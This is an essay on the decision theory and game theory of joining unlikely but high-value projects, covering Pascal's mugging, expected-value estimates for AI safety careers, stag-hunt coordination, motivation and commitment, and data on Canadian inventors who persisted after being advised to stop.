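# Working on unlikely but high-value projects: individual motivation and group coordination

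## What makes an unlikely project worth attempting

A long shot is a project that will probably fail but whose success would be worth a great deal. The physicist Leo Szilard took one on in the 1930s when he set out to find a nuclear chain reaction. Some people working on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, see their work as a long shot too. Decision theory and game theory both bear on whether to join such a project. Decision theory deals with how one person should choose when the outcome is uncertain. Game theory deals with choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It matters here because most long shots need many people, each of whom has to commit before knowing whether the rest will.

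The usual starting point is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A project with a 2% chance of producing 1,000 units of value, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 20. A project with an 80% chance of producing 10 units has an expected value of 8. By this measure the first project is much the better choice, even though it will produce nothing 49 times out of 50.

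Those odds put many people off, sometimes rightly. If the units are dollars and the person has rent to pay, the first 10 may matter more to her than the next 990. This reason for caution is weaker when the units are lives saved, since the thousandth life matters as much as the first. It is also weaker when many people take such risks at once. If fifty people each try a different project with these odds, and the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%.

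### The problem, the effort and the person

A figure like 2% usually combines several judgments, and people who argue about long shots often mix them up. Suppose astronomers put the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth at 50%. This is the probability that the problem is real. A thousand engineers are building something to deflect it, and if it is coming, they have a 30% chance of succeeding. This is the probability that the whole effort solves the problem. Another engineer joins and raises that chance to 30.01%. Her marginal contribution is the amount her work changes the whole effort's chance of success, which here is a hundredth of a percentage point. Since the asteroid has only a 50% chance of hitting Earth, the chance that she personally saves the world is half of that, or one in 20,000.

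Even if she is certain of the collision, she might make no difference, either because the team already has all the people it can use or because nothing anyone builds will work. So a high probability of disaster is a poor guide to whether she should apply.

### Pascal's mugging and the dispute over fanaticism

A one-in-20,000 chance of saving eight billion people has an expected value of 400,000 lives, which seems like a very good reason to attempt a project. The expected value is the same when the chance is one in 20 trillion and the payoff is a billion times larger, but at some point most people stop trusting the calculation.

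Bostrom (2009) presents the worry as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*, a name he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. An unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to use magic to repay him the next day. Pascal puts the probability that he will do so at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger accepts that figure and promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The promise then has an expected value of 100 happy days, while the wallet is worth only one to Pascal, so he hands it over because he is committed to maximising expected value. If Pascal had chosen a lower probability, the mugger could have made up for it by promising more days.

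Pascal's mugging does not depend on magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint of beer. He says that a plague is coming, that the brewery also makes vaccines, and that the price of one pint will keep the electricity on at the vaccine plant. The descendant gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and the brewery claim one in a million, which makes one in a quadrillion for the whole story. But humanity's future might contain ten quadrillion lives, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation, and the descendant buys it.

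Philosophers call the principle behind these surrenders fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the claim that, for any sure outcome, however good, and any probability above zero, however tiny, some prize is large enough that a chance of winning it at that probability is better than the sure outcome. His example is a donor with $2,000. She can buy bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance of giving endless happy lives to minds in the far future.

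Few philosophers defend giving to the research. Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Others, including many economists, prefer to cap how much any outcome can count, so that past some point a larger benefit adds almost nothing.

Wilkinson thinks that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. One of his arguments uses a chain of trades. Suppose someone will multiply a prize by ten if you give up a hundredth of your chance of winning it. That looks like a good trade, and so does another on the same terms. But 2,000 such trades turn a certainty into a chance of less than one in 500 million. Anyone unwilling to accept that result has to refuse one of the trades, and it is hard to say which. He also argues that if you reject fanaticism, your ranking of two gambles can depend on what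 happened in ancient Egypt, which neither gamble can affect. In response to the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, he points out that intuitions about small probabilities are generally bad. For example, jurors convict as readily on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million.

We can defend a project with a 2% chance of success without settling this dispute, which is about probabilities that can shrink without limit. Lewis (2023), in *Most*, small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, argues that ordinary prudence applies even to very small probabilities, and sets a deliberately cautious threshold of one in a million. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure brings down an airliner on fewer than one flight in a million, yet pilots rehearse for it throughout their careers and nobody thinks they are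 being fooled. Asteroids large enough to end civilisation are rarer still, and most people are glad that astronomers look for them. Some of these precautions may be excessive, but Lewis answers that the objection would then be that they cost more than they save, not that the probability was too small to consider. His examples are a limited guide to choosing a project, because rehearsing an engine failure takes a pilot a few hours, while a career takes decades and means giving up correspondingly larger alternatives.

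In an unpublished draft, *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek doubts that a tiny probability of success is what makes an offer a Pascal's mugging. Suppose a warlord is withholding medicine from millions of children and offers, in return for your pocket change, to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Kaczmarek would pay, and expects most people to feel the same. He would not pay a shifty man who promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension with a spell, even if the two offers had equal expected value. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely but fits our best understanding of how the world works. The spell works only if that understanding is wrong, and Kaczmarek holds that a rational person may ignore such outcomes. If he is right, a project that could succeed by ordinary means is not a mugging, however unlikely it is to succeed, but one still has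 to estimate its expected value to judge whether it is worth attempting.

### How large is one person's chance?

People who work on AI safety often hear that they have fallen for a Pascal's mugging, and a common answer is that the risk of an AI catastrophe is not small. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed this answer in April 2026 in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* ("p(doom)" is forum slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction). In his story, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. You think there is a one-in-a-bajillion chance that he is telling the truth, but the toss will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When you object that this sounds like a mugging, he replies that it can't be one, because the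 probability of hell is 50%.

Nobody should find that persuasive, because the decision depends on the probability that handing over the wallet changes where everyone goes, and the 50% has no bearing on that probability. Likewise, someone deciding whether to spend her career on AI safety needs to know her own chance of averting a catastrophe.

One reply to the essay limits its point to decisions by individuals. People who cite the high risk are often arguing about what a government or a whole society should do, and few doubt that a determined government could reduce the danger. The missing step, that action could reduce the danger, needs a separate argument only when the question is what one person should do.

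Thornley thinks the argument exists. He writes that the outcome is still open and that any reader is at most about four acquaintances away from the presidents and company heads who will shape it, so her chance of influencing it is far better than one in a bajillion. This is surely true, but it is a low bar. Almost everyone is a few acquaintances away from a president, yet very few people have ever changed a president's mind, so we can't infer from a short chain how much influence survives each link.

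Several people have tried to put a number on it. They usually start with the amount of risk that the whole field could remove and then work out one person's share. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a forum essay, uses a unit of its own, the microdoom, meaning a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. With eight billion people alive, averting one microdoom is worth about 8,000 lives in expectation. The essay's main model starts from an ideal workforce of 100,000 people, which would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, and has returns that diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of the workforce removes the same amount of risk. For a field of *n* people the reduction is then

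0.20 × ln(*n*) / ln(100,000)

and the step from 350 people to 351 averts about 49 microdooms. The field has grown since. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a rough calculation from 2026, puts it at between 1,000 and 2,000 people, and for fields of those sizes the formula gives about 17 and 9 microdooms for the next recruit.

The formula implies that the original 350 people have already cut the risk by 10 percentage points, which is a lot to take on trust. If those 10 points are shared equally, each person accounts for roughly 290 microdooms, six times what the 351st person adds, so dividing a field's achievements by its headcount badly overstates what a newcomer can do. In a second model from the same essay, a tenth of the people produce 90% of the results, and the median worker averts only 31 microdooms, against a mean of 286. Commenters argued for a further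 deduction because somebody else might have done the same research a little later. Some safety work may even do harm, although, according to the 2026 calculation, people disagree about whose work does.

That calculation also shows how much the answer depends on the inputs. In its low case, 10,000 researchers work for 20 years for a 1% chance of reducing the risk by 1%, and a year of one person's work saves about one life. In its middle case, 2,500 researchers work for five years for a 50% chance of a 5% reduction, and five minutes of one person's work saves a life. The expected reduction per researcher is one in 100 million in the low case and ten in a million in the middle case, which puts them on opposite sides of Lewis's line. The two cases differ mainly in how much good the field as a whole can do, which nobody has measured. The chance may well be large enough to take seriously, but the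 inputs are too uncertain for anyone to know that it is.

### When the result depends on who else joins

Even if the low figure is right and each person's chance is negligible, it does not follow that everybody should stay at home. A summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes an asteroid and a large number of cheap defences, each of which will very probably fail. If the people in charge of each defence round its chance of success down to zero, nobody launches anything, even though launching them all would be well worth it. Lewis raises the same problem with crossing the road. He roughly estimates that failing to look both ways once adds a risk of about 8 in a million. A pedestrian who ignored that risk at every crossing would never look, and the danger over a lifetime would be considerable.

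Unlike a pedestrian, who makes all of her own crossings, an engineer or researcher controls only her share of the work. Whether that share is worth contributing may depend on what everyone else does.

Game theorists study this problem with the stag hunt, in which hunters can go after a stag together or catch hares alone. Joining the stag hunt is the best choice if enough others join; otherwise, catching hares is better. The prisoner's dilemma looks similar, but each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, even though all would gain if all cooperated. The payoffs below, for one player, illustrate both games.

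| What happens | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| You join, the others join | 10 | 7 |
| You join, the others stay out | 0 | 0 |
| You stay out, the others join | 7 | 10 |
| You stay out, the others stay out | 7 | 3 |

In the stag hunt, write *s* for the payoff from joint success (10), *h* for the payoff from staying out (7) and *p* for the probability that the others join. Joining brings *s* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, so its expected value is *p* × *s*. Staying out brings *h* for certain. Joining is therefore at least as good whenever *p* × *s* ≥ *h*, that is, whenever

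*p* ≥ *h*/*s*

and with these payoffs the threshold is 7/10, or 70%. The figure comes from the payoffs alone; whether people in fact hold out for odds of that order is a separate question, which Yudkowsky raised in 2018 when he complained that people need to expect success.

The rule is harder to meet when the hunt needs many people. If it needs ten others who decide independently, each must be about 96.5% likely to join for the chance that all ten do to reach 70%. If someone who joins alone loses something, such as her job, so that her payoff is −10 instead of 0, the threshold rises from 70% to 85%.

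The same rule applies to a long shot if *s* is the expected value of the joint attempt. Suppose the project from the beginning has a 2% chance of producing 1,000, but only if everyone joins, while each person could instead work on something with an 80% chance of producing 10. Then *s* is 20, *h* is 8, and joining makes sense if the others are at least 40% likely to join. This assumes that each person cares about the total good done and does not divide it by the number of participants. At the 40% threshold, it makes sense to join even though the project has less than a 1% chance of succeeding.

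No such threshold exists in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs in the table, joining has an expected value of 7*p* and staying out has an expected value of 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 7*p* + 3. Staying out is better by 3 whatever *p* is, so a self-interested player would stay out even if certain that the others would join. Getting such a player to join requires changing the payoffs, for instance by penalizing those who stay out.

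In a stag hunt, by contrast, changing what people believe about one another can be enough to get them to cooperate. An assurance contract, a promise to act that binds only if a stated number of others make the same promise, removes the danger of joining alone. A costly signal is an act that shows commitment because an uncommitted person would be unwilling to do it. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Hunters who all want the stag can still lack common knowledge that they do. A hunter who is sure the others want it may go after hares anyway if he suspects they are unsure whether he wants it too.

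## Yudkowsky's 2018 complaint that people need to expect success, and the replies

The stag hunt rule gives the odds at which a person should join a risky joint effort. In a 2018 post, Yudkowsky complained that most people demand much better odds than they should for hard projects with long bad patches. He gave three of his own projects as examples: a long series of essays on reasoning, a novel-length piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, and research on AI alignment. He wrote that most people would have dropped any of these after the first few months of real difficulty unless they had thought success about ten times as likely as he did. His impression was that people need to believe they have about a 70% chance of success to keep going through bad times. Together, the two figures would put his own starting odds at about 7%, though he never states them.

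Yudkowsky thinks that people who estimate a project's odds from how such projects usually turn out are far too pessimistic, and that good reasoning can sometimes justify odds a hundred times higher than theirs. But he doubts that it can justify a 70% chance of success on a project like his. He thinks people who are "personally madly driven" to do the thing don't need odds that high. The only ways to get help from everyone else seem to be talking them into a false estimate or being so charismatic that they stop caring about the estimate. He asked whether anybody had found another way.

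Nobody has measured the 70% figure. Yudkowsky does not say how many people he had watched or how he knew what odds they had in mind, and people who leave a project rarely state the odds they gave it. He was also comparing them with himself. One commenter thought he was orders of magnitude more likely to succeed at these projects than most people interested in them. If so, some of those who quit may have judged their own chances correctly, and quit at odds of 2% rather than 60%. The general complaint has a little anecdotal support. Two people who had managed products at San Francisco-area technology companies told another commenter that nobody can run a project there without projecting near-certainty that it will succeed.

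### Making failure cheaper

The first remedy, which a reader suggested and Yudkowsky added to his post, is to pay people a lot of money to work on an interesting problem. Another reader pointed out that venture capitalists regularly find startup founders who work incredibly hard despite having less than a 30% chance of success, and had not heard of many who lost their motivation in the two years after getting funded. But founders are a poor test of the complaint, because many of them are the driven people it leaves out. The engineers they hire would be a better test.

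Pay is a benefit that people keep even if a project fails, and readers suggested several others, including skills, friends, fun and respect for having tried. These benefits lower the chance of success that people need to justify joining. In the earlier stag hunt example, joint success was worth 10 and staying out was worth 7, so a hunter needed a 70% chance of success. If taking part is worth a further 3 to her whether or not the hunt succeeds, she needs only (7 − 3)/10, or 40%.

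If taking part is worth 7 to her, she will join a hunt that has no chance of success. The problem with this remedy is that a salary that keeps people going through a difficult period will also keep them on a project they privately know is hopeless. It may not even get them through the difficult period. One commenter expected people with plenty of money to lose heart anyway if they saw no path to success, and added that early-stage projects can seldom raise enough to make anyone feel secure.

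Shame has the opposite effect and raises the threshold. A commenter who had persuaded people to attempt unlikely things said that it was largely a matter of making failure less painful. One person takes a failed attempt to mean that she tested a risky idea and should now test another, while someone else takes it to mean that she was arrogant to try and that everyone who doubted her was right. Suppose that success is worth 10 to each of them and the alternative is worth 4. If failure is worth 0 to the first person, she needs 40% odds. If failing would feel as bad to the second as succeeding would feel good, so that failure is worth −10, she needs 70%. She may already judge the odds accurately, in which case better arguments about them won't persuade her to try.

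Telling her that failure is nothing to be ashamed of may not move her either. The same commenter says many people readily agree with that but privately go on believing the opposite, so anyone who wants to change their minds has to understand why failure looks so damning to them. Another reader acted on Yudkowsky's post by applying for more things they were unlikely to get. This led to more failures and several unexpected successes, but a rejection could still spoil the reader's mood for days or weeks.

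The product managers look for an intermediate goal that the team can almost certainly reach, that will probably be useful in itself, and that brings the harder goal closer. For example, a group that hopes to predict earthquakes might begin by building a cheap network of sensors, which seismologists would want even if the predictions never worked. The group would also get regular feedback, which one commenter thought long shots usually lack, since people work on them for years before getting a single result that will probably be bad.

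Feedback also helps a researcher judge whether her problem can be solved. After two years without a result, she often cannot tell whether it needs a third year or has no solution. Another commenter illustrated this difficulty with a Russian saying about how hard it is to find a black cat in a dark room when there is no cat. If the sensors pick up nothing unusual before the first twenty earthquakes, she has some evidence about which is true.

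But dividing a project into steps does not by itself improve its odds. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only 35%. One of the steps must also include the hard part, and a team that takes on only what it is almost sure to finish will keep putting that step off.

### Is quitting a mistake?

One commenter saw no problem to fix, and asked why someone should keep working on a project if they are not driven, are not earning anything and do not expect it to succeed.

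The obvious answer is expected value, and another commenter gave alignment as an example. Someone might think alignment is worth working hard on even with a 30% chance of success. She would be eager to work on it at 70%, and on reflection she doesn't think the difference should change her decision. If she still can't get herself to work on it at 30%, something has gone wrong.

That second condition is crucial because the project's expected value at 70% is more than twice what it is at 30%, so she may well have something better to do at 30% but not at 70%. Preferring likely successes is a mistake only when it leads her to turn down a long shot that she herself judges better than her alternatives.

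The sceptic suspected that many people who claim to reason this way don't. In his imagined conversation, Alice tells Bob that her project is enormously important. Bob doubts it but can't say why, so he agrees to help and then does nothing. When she asks him about it, he blames his motivation, and she tries to fix that. She can't easily tell Bob from someone who is convinced but discouraged, because he will agree with anything to end the conversation. She would learn more if he could refuse without having to win the argument.

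### Doubts about colleagues

Yudkowsky was writing about group projects, and in a group the demand for 70% may be partly a demand for reliable colleagues. Suppose a project needs five people and has a 60% chance of working if all of them stay to the end. If each stays with probability 0.9, and they decide independently, the chance that the project succeeds is

0.60 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.35

and if each stays with probability 0.99, it is 57%. So a member who starts to doubt her colleagues, and cuts her estimate from 57% to 35%, may simply be right. The technology is as promising as it was before, but the project is much less likely to succeed.

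Her doubts can also change whether she should join. Say that success is worth 100 and her best alternative is worth 40. She is sure that she will stay, so only the other four are in doubt. If each of them is 99% likely to stay, joining is worth about 58, and she should join. If each is 90% likely to stay, joining is worth about 39, and she should take the alternative. When her colleagues make the same calculation about her and each other, all five can leave a project they would have been glad to finish together.

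A team like this could never satisfy someone who insists on a 70% chance of success. Even if the technology were certain to work, five people who each have a 90% chance of staying would all remain at the end only 59% of the time. Each would need at least a 93% chance of staying to bring that to 70%. If people insist on 70%, they will turn down most long group projects, however good the idea is.

Doubt about colleagues cannot be the whole explanation. Yudkowsky wrote the essays and the fan fiction himself, so someone else in his place would have had no team to doubt and, if he is right, would still have given up. But the remedy depends on what people doubt. Only better technology or a better argument should reassure people who doubt the technology. Promises can help if people doubt one another, and keeping those promises makes the project more likely to succeed.

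In a later online discussion, someone described how false confidence can bind people as a promise would. Suppose some friends are thinking of starting a band. Each privately gives it a 70% chance of success if everyone stays and almost none if anyone leaves, and each will leave if their 70% estimate falls below 50%. Opinions fluctuate, so someone's estimate will probably fall below 50% eventually, and since they can all foresee this, they might as well not start. But if they all say they are certain of success, each would lose face by leaving. This works even if they all suspect one another of exaggerating.

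The harm comes later, if the band is failing and every member knows it but thinks saying so would be a betrayal. One reader of Yudkowsky's post was most alarmed by its implications for honesty. The reader had struggled with whether to tell friends that their projects would probably fail, even when those projects were the right thing for them to work on. If the friends need to hear that their chance of success is 70% and the honest estimate is 20%, telling them might end a project that ought to continue. If nobody tells them, they form a false picture of what they can achieve, and so do the people around them who are deciding what to attempt next.

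### Backing a project without predicting success

Salamon (2024), in *Believing In*, suggests resolving this by separating two things that people call belief. While testing material for workshops on reasoning, she asked volunteers to write down something they believed. She expected predictions and got answers like "the environment" and "kindness". She now thinks the volunteers were describing something different from predictions and just as useful, though at the time she thought they didn't know what a belief was. A prediction is like a bet that doesn't affect the outcome, while believing in something is more like backing a project on a crowdfunding site, which helps decide whether the project happens.

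In one of Salamon's examples, Bob is opening a bakery. Saying that he believes in it means that he is investing in it and will probably keep doing so through considerable hardship, even though he won't be too surprised if it fails. Salamon thinks the people around him often care more about how committed he is than about the odds he gives, and the five-person example shows why they might. His partners need to know both how likely the bakery is to succeed if everyone stays and how likely Bob is to stay. He can consistently give a low estimate for the first and a high one for the second.

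They also have to be able to see his commitment, so she thinks people should often believe in things publicly. For example, someone who wants to turn a party into a dance party wants to know, before getting up, who else would dance. She also recommends simple aims, and thinks Yudkowsky's research institute worked much better once it had spun off its conferences and workshops and had only alignment research to focus on.

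Acting wholeheartedly on a plan one doesn't expect to work takes practice. Salamon might set out to finish a difficult email in three hours, although she expects it to take ten, allowing for interruptions and second thoughts. The three-hour target is the better guide to how long she should spend on any one sentence. She learned to separate such targets from her forecasts partly by playing difficult games for about 20 hours, trying her hardest to win while knowing she probably wouldn't. She thinks separating the two was hard at first partly because missing a target felt like a blow to her ego.

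She also offers a test for telling this kind of leadership from deception, which is whether the leader's words would still have their effect if listeners could see how he came up with them. An owner who exaggerates his sales prospects to attract investors fails the test. Bob would pass it if he told his partners that he gives the bakery one chance in five and is staying for two years regardless. The band is harder to classify because its members' claims of certainty bind them to one another even when everyone knows they are exaggerating, but would deceive a record company that took the claims literally.

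One reviewer found little new in the idea, arguing that to believe in a project is to predict that investing in it will do some good and to declare publicly that you are investing. Salamon could accept most of that, since her own definition is similar and neither part requires anyone to predict success. The reviewer's more serious complaint is that the three-hour email is a case of mild self-deception, in which she tampers with her own forecast to motivate herself. If the target works only because part of her expects to hit it, she has not separated believing in something from predicting it. Her experience with the games suggests that she has, and two acquaintances report learning something similar, but these are all self-reports.

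Another reviewer at first thought the idea was dangerous because it might interfere with people's habit of thinking for themselves and sharing what they saw. Almost two years later, the reviewer was using it often and found it helpful. But the review's main example is a friend who takes on large projects, and whose goals are more achievable than his colleagues think because "he has delusion on his side". If that counts as believing in something, then believing in something can still rely on the bad reasoning that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. It is unclear whether a whole team can learn to do better. Salamon sees no obstacle in principle, and asks her readers how it has gone for them.

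### Committing to what one will probably fail at

Philosophers were arguing long before this about whether people may commit to something before the evidence supports it. In *The Will to Believe, and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy* (1897), James defends doing so in cases where believing something helps to make it true. He imagines a climber who can escape his position only by a terrible leap. The climber will jump well if he trusts himself, but if he dwells on his doubts, he will hesitate until he jumps in despair and falls. Whichever he believes will turn out to be true, so James advises him to hold the belief that saves his life.

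The climber example applies less well to long shots than it seems to. In a second telling, reprinted as *Self-Verifying Beliefs*, the climber has never attempted anything similar and has no evidence that he can make the leap. People who join long shots usually do have evidence about their chances, and most of it is discouraging. Even if confidence raises the climber's chance from 20% to 60%, the story justifies him only in believing he has a 60% chance, not in being certain he will succeed. He also jumps only once, while people on a long project have to keep deciding whether to go on, and the confidence that got them started may stop them from noticing that the project is failing.

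Another example from James is closer to the problem of the five colleagues. A few robbers can loot a whole train of brave passengers, because the robbers can count on one another while each passenger fears that he will be shot before anyone backs him up. If every passenger believed that the rest would fight back with him, they would all fight back, and nobody would try to rob trains. James was describing a stag hunt, decades before game theorists took it up. The climber's confidence steadies his feet whatever anyone else believes, but a passenger who acts on his confidence alone gets shot, so it helps him only if the others share it.

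James was more cautious than his examples suggest. In his preface he defends a person's right to act on faith at "his personal risk", and the commanders he admires had first considered everything that might count against them. The leader of a five-person project also risks four other people's time, which is a good reason to tell them the odds.

In *Grit* (2019), Morton and Paul discuss a bolder view from Berislav Marušić's book *Evidence and Agency*. Marušić thinks that if you sincerely resolve to run a marathon, you should believe you will run it, even though many people who make that resolution never reach the start. Their record may be a good reason not to make the resolution, or to train harder once you have. But he thinks you should not use it to predict what you will do, because whether you run is up to you.

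He limits this to actions that are up to us, meaning those we will not fail at as long as we keep trying. Morton and Paul object that almost nothing that calls for grit meets this condition. A novelist can keep trying all her life and never find an audience. Most long shots fail the condition too, but each member's decision to stay in a group project may meet it. If Marušić is right, Bob can resolve to give the bakery two years and believe that he will, however many bakers give up in the first year. His partners have to go by the evidence, such as whether he has kept promises like this before, because whether he stays is not up to them.

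Morton and Paul argue that quitting is often not a failure of willpower. A graduate student whose papers keep getting rejected may leave academia because she has concluded that she will not succeed, even though she values the career as much as ever. They cite an experiment by Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker on spatial reasoning tests, where men usually outscore women. The gap nearly disappeared when everyone had to answer every question, which suggests that less confident people had been giving up on questions they could have answered. Skipping a question is very different from abandoning a career, but in both cases people can lose something by trusting their doubts too readily.

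But the doubts often rest on good evidence. Most successful novelists were rejected many times, but so were far more people who never succeeded. Suppose a writer values success at 100 and could have a legal career worth 25. While she thinks her chance of success is 30%, she should write. When rejections lower it to 20%, she should apply to law school. Morton and Paul agree that expected value requires this, but think a person who always behaved this way would need a good deal of luck to finish anything difficult, since nearly every difficult project looks hopeless at some point.

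She could refuse to reconsider, but then she would carry on even when she ought to stop, and she would learn nothing from her rejections. Morton and Paul propose that she look at all the evidence but demand more of it than an impartial observer would before she lowers her estimate. They think this can be rational because the same evidence often supports more than one reasonable estimate, and a person with a commitment may adopt a policy, within that range, that helps her keep it. Some people should not adopt such a policy, such as someone in severe poverty, who may do better to react quickly to bad news because losing years on a failing plan would be a serious hardship.

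*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that this leaves a gap between how people should reason before and after they commit themselves. Ten rejections might be enough to show that the writer should never have started but not enough to show that she should stop. The essay holds that persevering requires being rational about what to do, and needs no special standard for what to believe. *Hope as a Source of Grit* (2021) instead explains perseverance through hope, which people can have even for things they think unlikely.

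Even if Morton and Paul are right, the latitude they allow is too small to solve Yudkowsky's problem. Evidence that supports a 7% chance of success might also support 12%, but hardly 70%. Their policy also works by slowing a person's loss of confidence, so it offers little to someone who thought from the start that the project would probably fail.

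## Canadian inventors who carried on after being advised to stop

Canadian inventors could get a more careful opinion of their work than a novelist gets from publishers' rejections. From 1976 the Inventor's Assistance Program, which began at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, assessed inventions and advised their inventors whether to go on. The Canadian Industrial Innovation Centre ran the programme mainly for people who invent outside companies and research laboratories. Cummer (1998), who headed the centre, reports in *Commercializing Inventions* that the programme had assessed almost 12,000 inventions by then. More than a quarter of the inventions were household and consumer products.

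According to *Profitable Advice* (Åstebro and Gerchak, 2001), the programme charged a fee of 262 Canadian dollars in 1995, and fees covered about half of its expenses. Analysts assessed each invention on 37 factors, such as production, demand and competition, and wrote a detailed report. Cummer groups their verdicts into five ratings. A meant that the inventor could go on, B that the inventor could go on after gathering more data, and C that the inventor could go on but returns would probably be modest. D meant that the analysts advised against further development, and E that they strongly advised against it.

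In the spring of 1996, researchers at Waterloo telephoned people who had used the programme between 1977 and 1993. About 61% of those in the sample responded, and their responses covered 1,095 inventions. Thomas Åstebro, who conducted the study, later published several papers about these inventors. Cummer reports the following early results.

| Rating | Inventions | Number that made any sales | Share that made any sales | Share of inventors who followed the advice |
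|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 6 | 25% | 91% |
| B | 45 | 5 | 11% | 83% |
| C | 204 | 33 | 16% | 79% |
| D | 657 | 27 | 4% | 49% |
| E | 163 | 3 | 2% | 59% |

Three-quarters of the inventors got a D or an E, and about half of them carried on anyway. Cummer thinks their lack of success shows they should have stopped.

The ratings were clearly informative, but the table understates the chances of inventions rated D or E, because about half of their inventors stopped working on them and so could not make a sale. Roughly 400 inventors with those ratings carried on. If all 30 of the sales successes came from that group, its success rate was between 7% and 8%, about twice the rate in the table. The same correction raises the rate for the A, B and C inventions from 16% to about 20%. An inventor who planned to continue regardless of the rating therefore had nearly three times the chance of making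 a sale if the rating was favourable. Even this difference may exaggerate how much the analysts knew, since a favourable report may have helped some inventors raise money.

A low chance of making a sale is also not enough to tell whether the inventors should have stopped, because that depends on what they stood to gain and what it cost them to try.

### What the inventions earned

*The Return to Independent Invention* (Åstebro, 2003) calculates the returns on 1,091 of these inventions. Someone who had paid for all of them would have earned an average of 11.4% a year before tax. This is more than a safe investment pays but less than the long-run return on high-risk securities or on funds that invest in very young companies.

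Hardly any inventor's result was close to the average. Only 75 of the 1,091 inventions reached the market, and 60% of those lost money, so about 30 inventors, fewer than 3%, came out ahead. But Åstebro reports that six of the inventions had returns above 1,400%. An investor with a stake in every invention could be fairly confident of owning a few like these, while an inventor with a single idea had about one chance in 180 of having one.

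The 11.4% figure is also a poor guide to what an inventor with a D or an E could expect. Åstebro found significantly higher returns for some classes of invention that could have been identified in advance, so the others presumably did worse than average. And if most of the profit came from six inventions, a sample with three such successes, or nine, would have given a very different figure.

So on average these inventors could have done better by investing in risky shares, and almost all of them would have been better off financially if they had never started. Why did so many go on after an expert told them to stop?

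### Five reasons to carry on

*Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007) found that after being advised to stop, 29% of inventors kept spending money and 51% kept spending time. There are at least five possible reasons, and most inventors probably had more than one. In principle, we could tell these reasons apart by changing one thing about an inventor's situation and seeing whether she stops.

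| Why she carries on | What should make her stop |
|---|---|
| She overestimates her chances | Convincing her of the true odds |
| She likes small chances of large gains | Replacing the prize with a smaller, likelier one of equal expected value |
| She is reluctant to write off what she has spent | Refunding it |
| She enjoys the work | Having somebody else finish the invention for her |
| She can quit cheaply if the next step fails | Making her pay for every step in advance |

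The inventor studies were surveys, so their evidence on these questions is indirect. It is strongest for the first reason. Åstebro and colleagues found that inventors were more optimistic than the general population, and that optimists spent 166% more than pessimists after being advised to stop. Inventors were also more overconfident in their own judgment, but this had no effect on whether they persevered. This second result doesn't rule out overconfidence in the ordinary sense, because someone can have a modest opinion of his own judgment and still give his invention far better odds than the evidence supports.

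In the thesis *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, Adomdza studied clients of a Canadian evaluation agency and also found that optimistic inventors were more likely to carry on, but overconfident ones were not. Inventors with an illusion of control, who think they can influence things that are up to chance or other people, were also more likely to carry on.

Some of those who carried on may have been taking the advice seriously. The Centre's reports listed each invention's main weaknesses, and the Centre suggested that clients who wanted to proceed anyway deal with those first. An inventor who spent another month trying to fix the fault that had earned her a D would count as having ignored the advice, even though doing so may have been sensible.

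Past spending also mattered. In the 2007 study, inventors who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. This may be the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of what one has already put into it, but Gwern argues in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* that many apparent cases are not mistakes. Suppose an invention needs $12,000 of work and will bring in $5,000 on average. Nobody should start on it, but an inventor who has already spent $10,000 should finish, because spending another $2,000 will bring in $5,000 on average. Inventors who have spent a lot may also have more money or more ambitious inventions. To show that they were making a mistake, we would have to compare inventors who had spent different amounts but had the same prospects and the same amount of work left.

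A taste for small chances of large gains would explain why people enter a field in which six inventions in a thousand do spectacularly well and almost everyone else loses. Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto (2015), in *Skewness seeking*, looked for this taste in a laboratory, using college students and experienced executives. Both groups chose riskier lotteries when the lotteries offered a small chance of a large prize. The researchers considered three explanations: people might love risk itself, they might optimistically give too much weight to good outcomes, or they might struggle to tell small probabilities apart, so that a 1% chance feels much like a 5% chance. They found no role for love of risk. If inventors resemble these people, their taste for long odds may be partly another form of the first reason discussed in this section, because they are drawn by a chance that feels larger than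 it is.

Enjoyment could explain why more inventors kept spending time than money. Since 51% kept spending time and only 29% kept spending money, at least 22% continued to spend time but no money, as one might on a hobby. For them, the financial return leaves out much of what they got from inventing. But some of them may have stopped spending money because they had run out of it. When the Waterloo survey asked why inventions had not reached the market, 28% of those who answered mentioned a lack of capital. Enjoyment also does little to explain why optimists spent so much more than pessimists, unless optimists enjoy inventing more.

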